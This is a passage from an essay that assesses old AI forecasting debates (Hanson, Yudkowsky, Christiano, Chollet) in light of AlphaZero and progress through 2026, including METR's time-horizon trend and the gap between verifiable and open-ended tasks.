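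| Would Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, lead to AI? | Yudkowsky, who said no | No: AlphaZero did without expert rules of play |
| Would an improvement in one AI system help others? | Hanson, who said yes | Yes: one method worked in several games, and outsiders copied it |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Hanson, who doubted it | No: AlphaZero used 5,000 chips to generate its games |
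| Can a good design do without human knowledge? | Unclear, leaning to Hanson, who thought such knowledge vital | Yes, at least in Go |

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero supported Hanson's view on computing power more than Yudkowsky acknowledged when he cited their simple design. In 2008, Yudkowsky thought a desktop computer of that year could probably run a mind about as smart as a person's. The retrospective points out that progress over the next decade depended heavily on growing computing power, and AlphaZero fits that pattern.

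AlphaGo Zero mastered Go without studying human games, but this was a poor guide to how much later AI systems would rely on human knowledge. DeepMind's later StarCraft II program began by learning from human games, and GPT-4 learned from a large share of everything people have written. The retrospective gives Hanson the edge only if language models matter more to general intelligence than AlphaGo Zero does, which it called uncertain. Events since then have mostly settled that question in Hanson's favor, because the broadest systems of 2026 are language models. One reader of the retrospective went further, calling game-playing AI "an exception rather than the rule" because the AI systems that people found useful relied on imitating humans.

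Yudkowsky later claimed that GPT-3's breadth confirmed his view, since Hanson had expected separate training for each domain. The retrospective found no clear prediction by Yudkowsky that simple designs would generalise widely. It still gave him an obvious advantage on general designs and short timelines, and Hanson one on computing power, investment and large projects that sell to the world. That seems fair. AlphaZero did point towards general designs, but it is hard to say that it foreshadowed language models. The transformer came from translation research in 2017, the same year as AlphaZero, and did not draw on it.

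In his debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky said that MuZero and GPT-3 both had "a weirdly shallow kind of generality", which covered many tasks but was shallower than a chimpanzee's.

Drexler's expectation that AI would take over parts of AI research has held up well. A November 2026 study by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AlphaZero illustrated Drexler's argument, but the argument did not depend on games.

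Chollet was right that mastering a game would not make a network good at unfamiliar ones, but he underestimated how soon other systems would solve his puzzles. Metaculus forecasters expected the top score on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format, to reach 96.5% before 2027. Agents trained only on games contributed little to progress on these puzzles, so their earlier success was again a poor guide to what followed.

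### Most forecasts were too slow

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts by several groups with 18 months of events. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

Some of the largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% a year early and 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate of when AI would solve an open problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

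Todd gives two reasons why the forecasts underestimated progress. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so many of the forecasts assumed a rate between the old one and the new one. Todd had also misjudged how scores rise over time. If a system's odds of solving a problem double at regular intervals, a score that goes from 2% to about 4% in one interval will later go from 10% to about 18% in an interval of the same length. Someone who expects the first gain of two points to repeat will predict 12%.

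Taking AlphaZero more seriously might have produced better forecasts in mathematics. Proof checkers supply the exact feedback that these methods need, and AlphaProof was already using this feedback in 2024. Someone who had asked which valuable fields most resembled Go would have put mathematics and programming near the top. But the game results gave no reason to expect 2026 in particular. The new systems also began with a huge amount of human writing, which AlphaZero had seemed to make unnecessary.

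Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and it has had none. Christiano mainly predicted that world output would double over four years before it first doubled within one. Neither doubling has happened, so his prediction, the broadest claim in that debate, remains untested.

### Longer tasks, if a computer can check them

METR's time horizon gives a calendar measure of progress outside games. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the horizon on METR's tasks, most of them in software, is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a horizon of one hour becomes about ten hours in a year:

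2^(12 / 3.6) ≈ 10

The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours by November 2026. Those two figures imply a doubling about every 4.2 months, a little slower than METR's estimate.

A 27-hour horizon does not mean that a model works for 27 hours, or that it can do everything a person could do in that time. The model's running time is a separate quantity, as with AlphaZero's four hours. The trend is better evidence about pace than any game result, because it follows one measure across successive models and the tasks resemble paid work. No game-playing result implied a doubling time of 3.6 months. DQN, AlphaZero and MuZero came years apart and had different aims, so they do not form a trend to extrapolate.

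The selection problem remains because tasks that a computer can score are the easiest to put into a test. METR's latest update includes some that need more judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America attributes the models' uneven performance to their training by reinforcement learning, which has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is hard to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

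In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their own tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by AI agents. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they think most tests of it measure the kind of task AI does best.

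This gap was the outcome easiest to predict from the record of game playing, because the methods depended so heavily on exact feedback. Anyone who noticed this could have expected fast progress in proofs and code and slower progress in judging which research is worth doing, but could not have known how wide the gap would be or how long it would last. Language models can do a good deal of open-ended work that no game-playing system could attempt, and the next few models may be able to complete some of METR's open-ended tasks.

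Kapoor and colleagues also expect organisations and institutions to change more slowly than AI does. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, while clinical trials still take years. They ask whether computer simulation could shorten this delay by replacing some of the testing, and whether regulators could change their procedures. A simulation that accurate would also give a learning program something to practise on, which medicine has mostly lacked.
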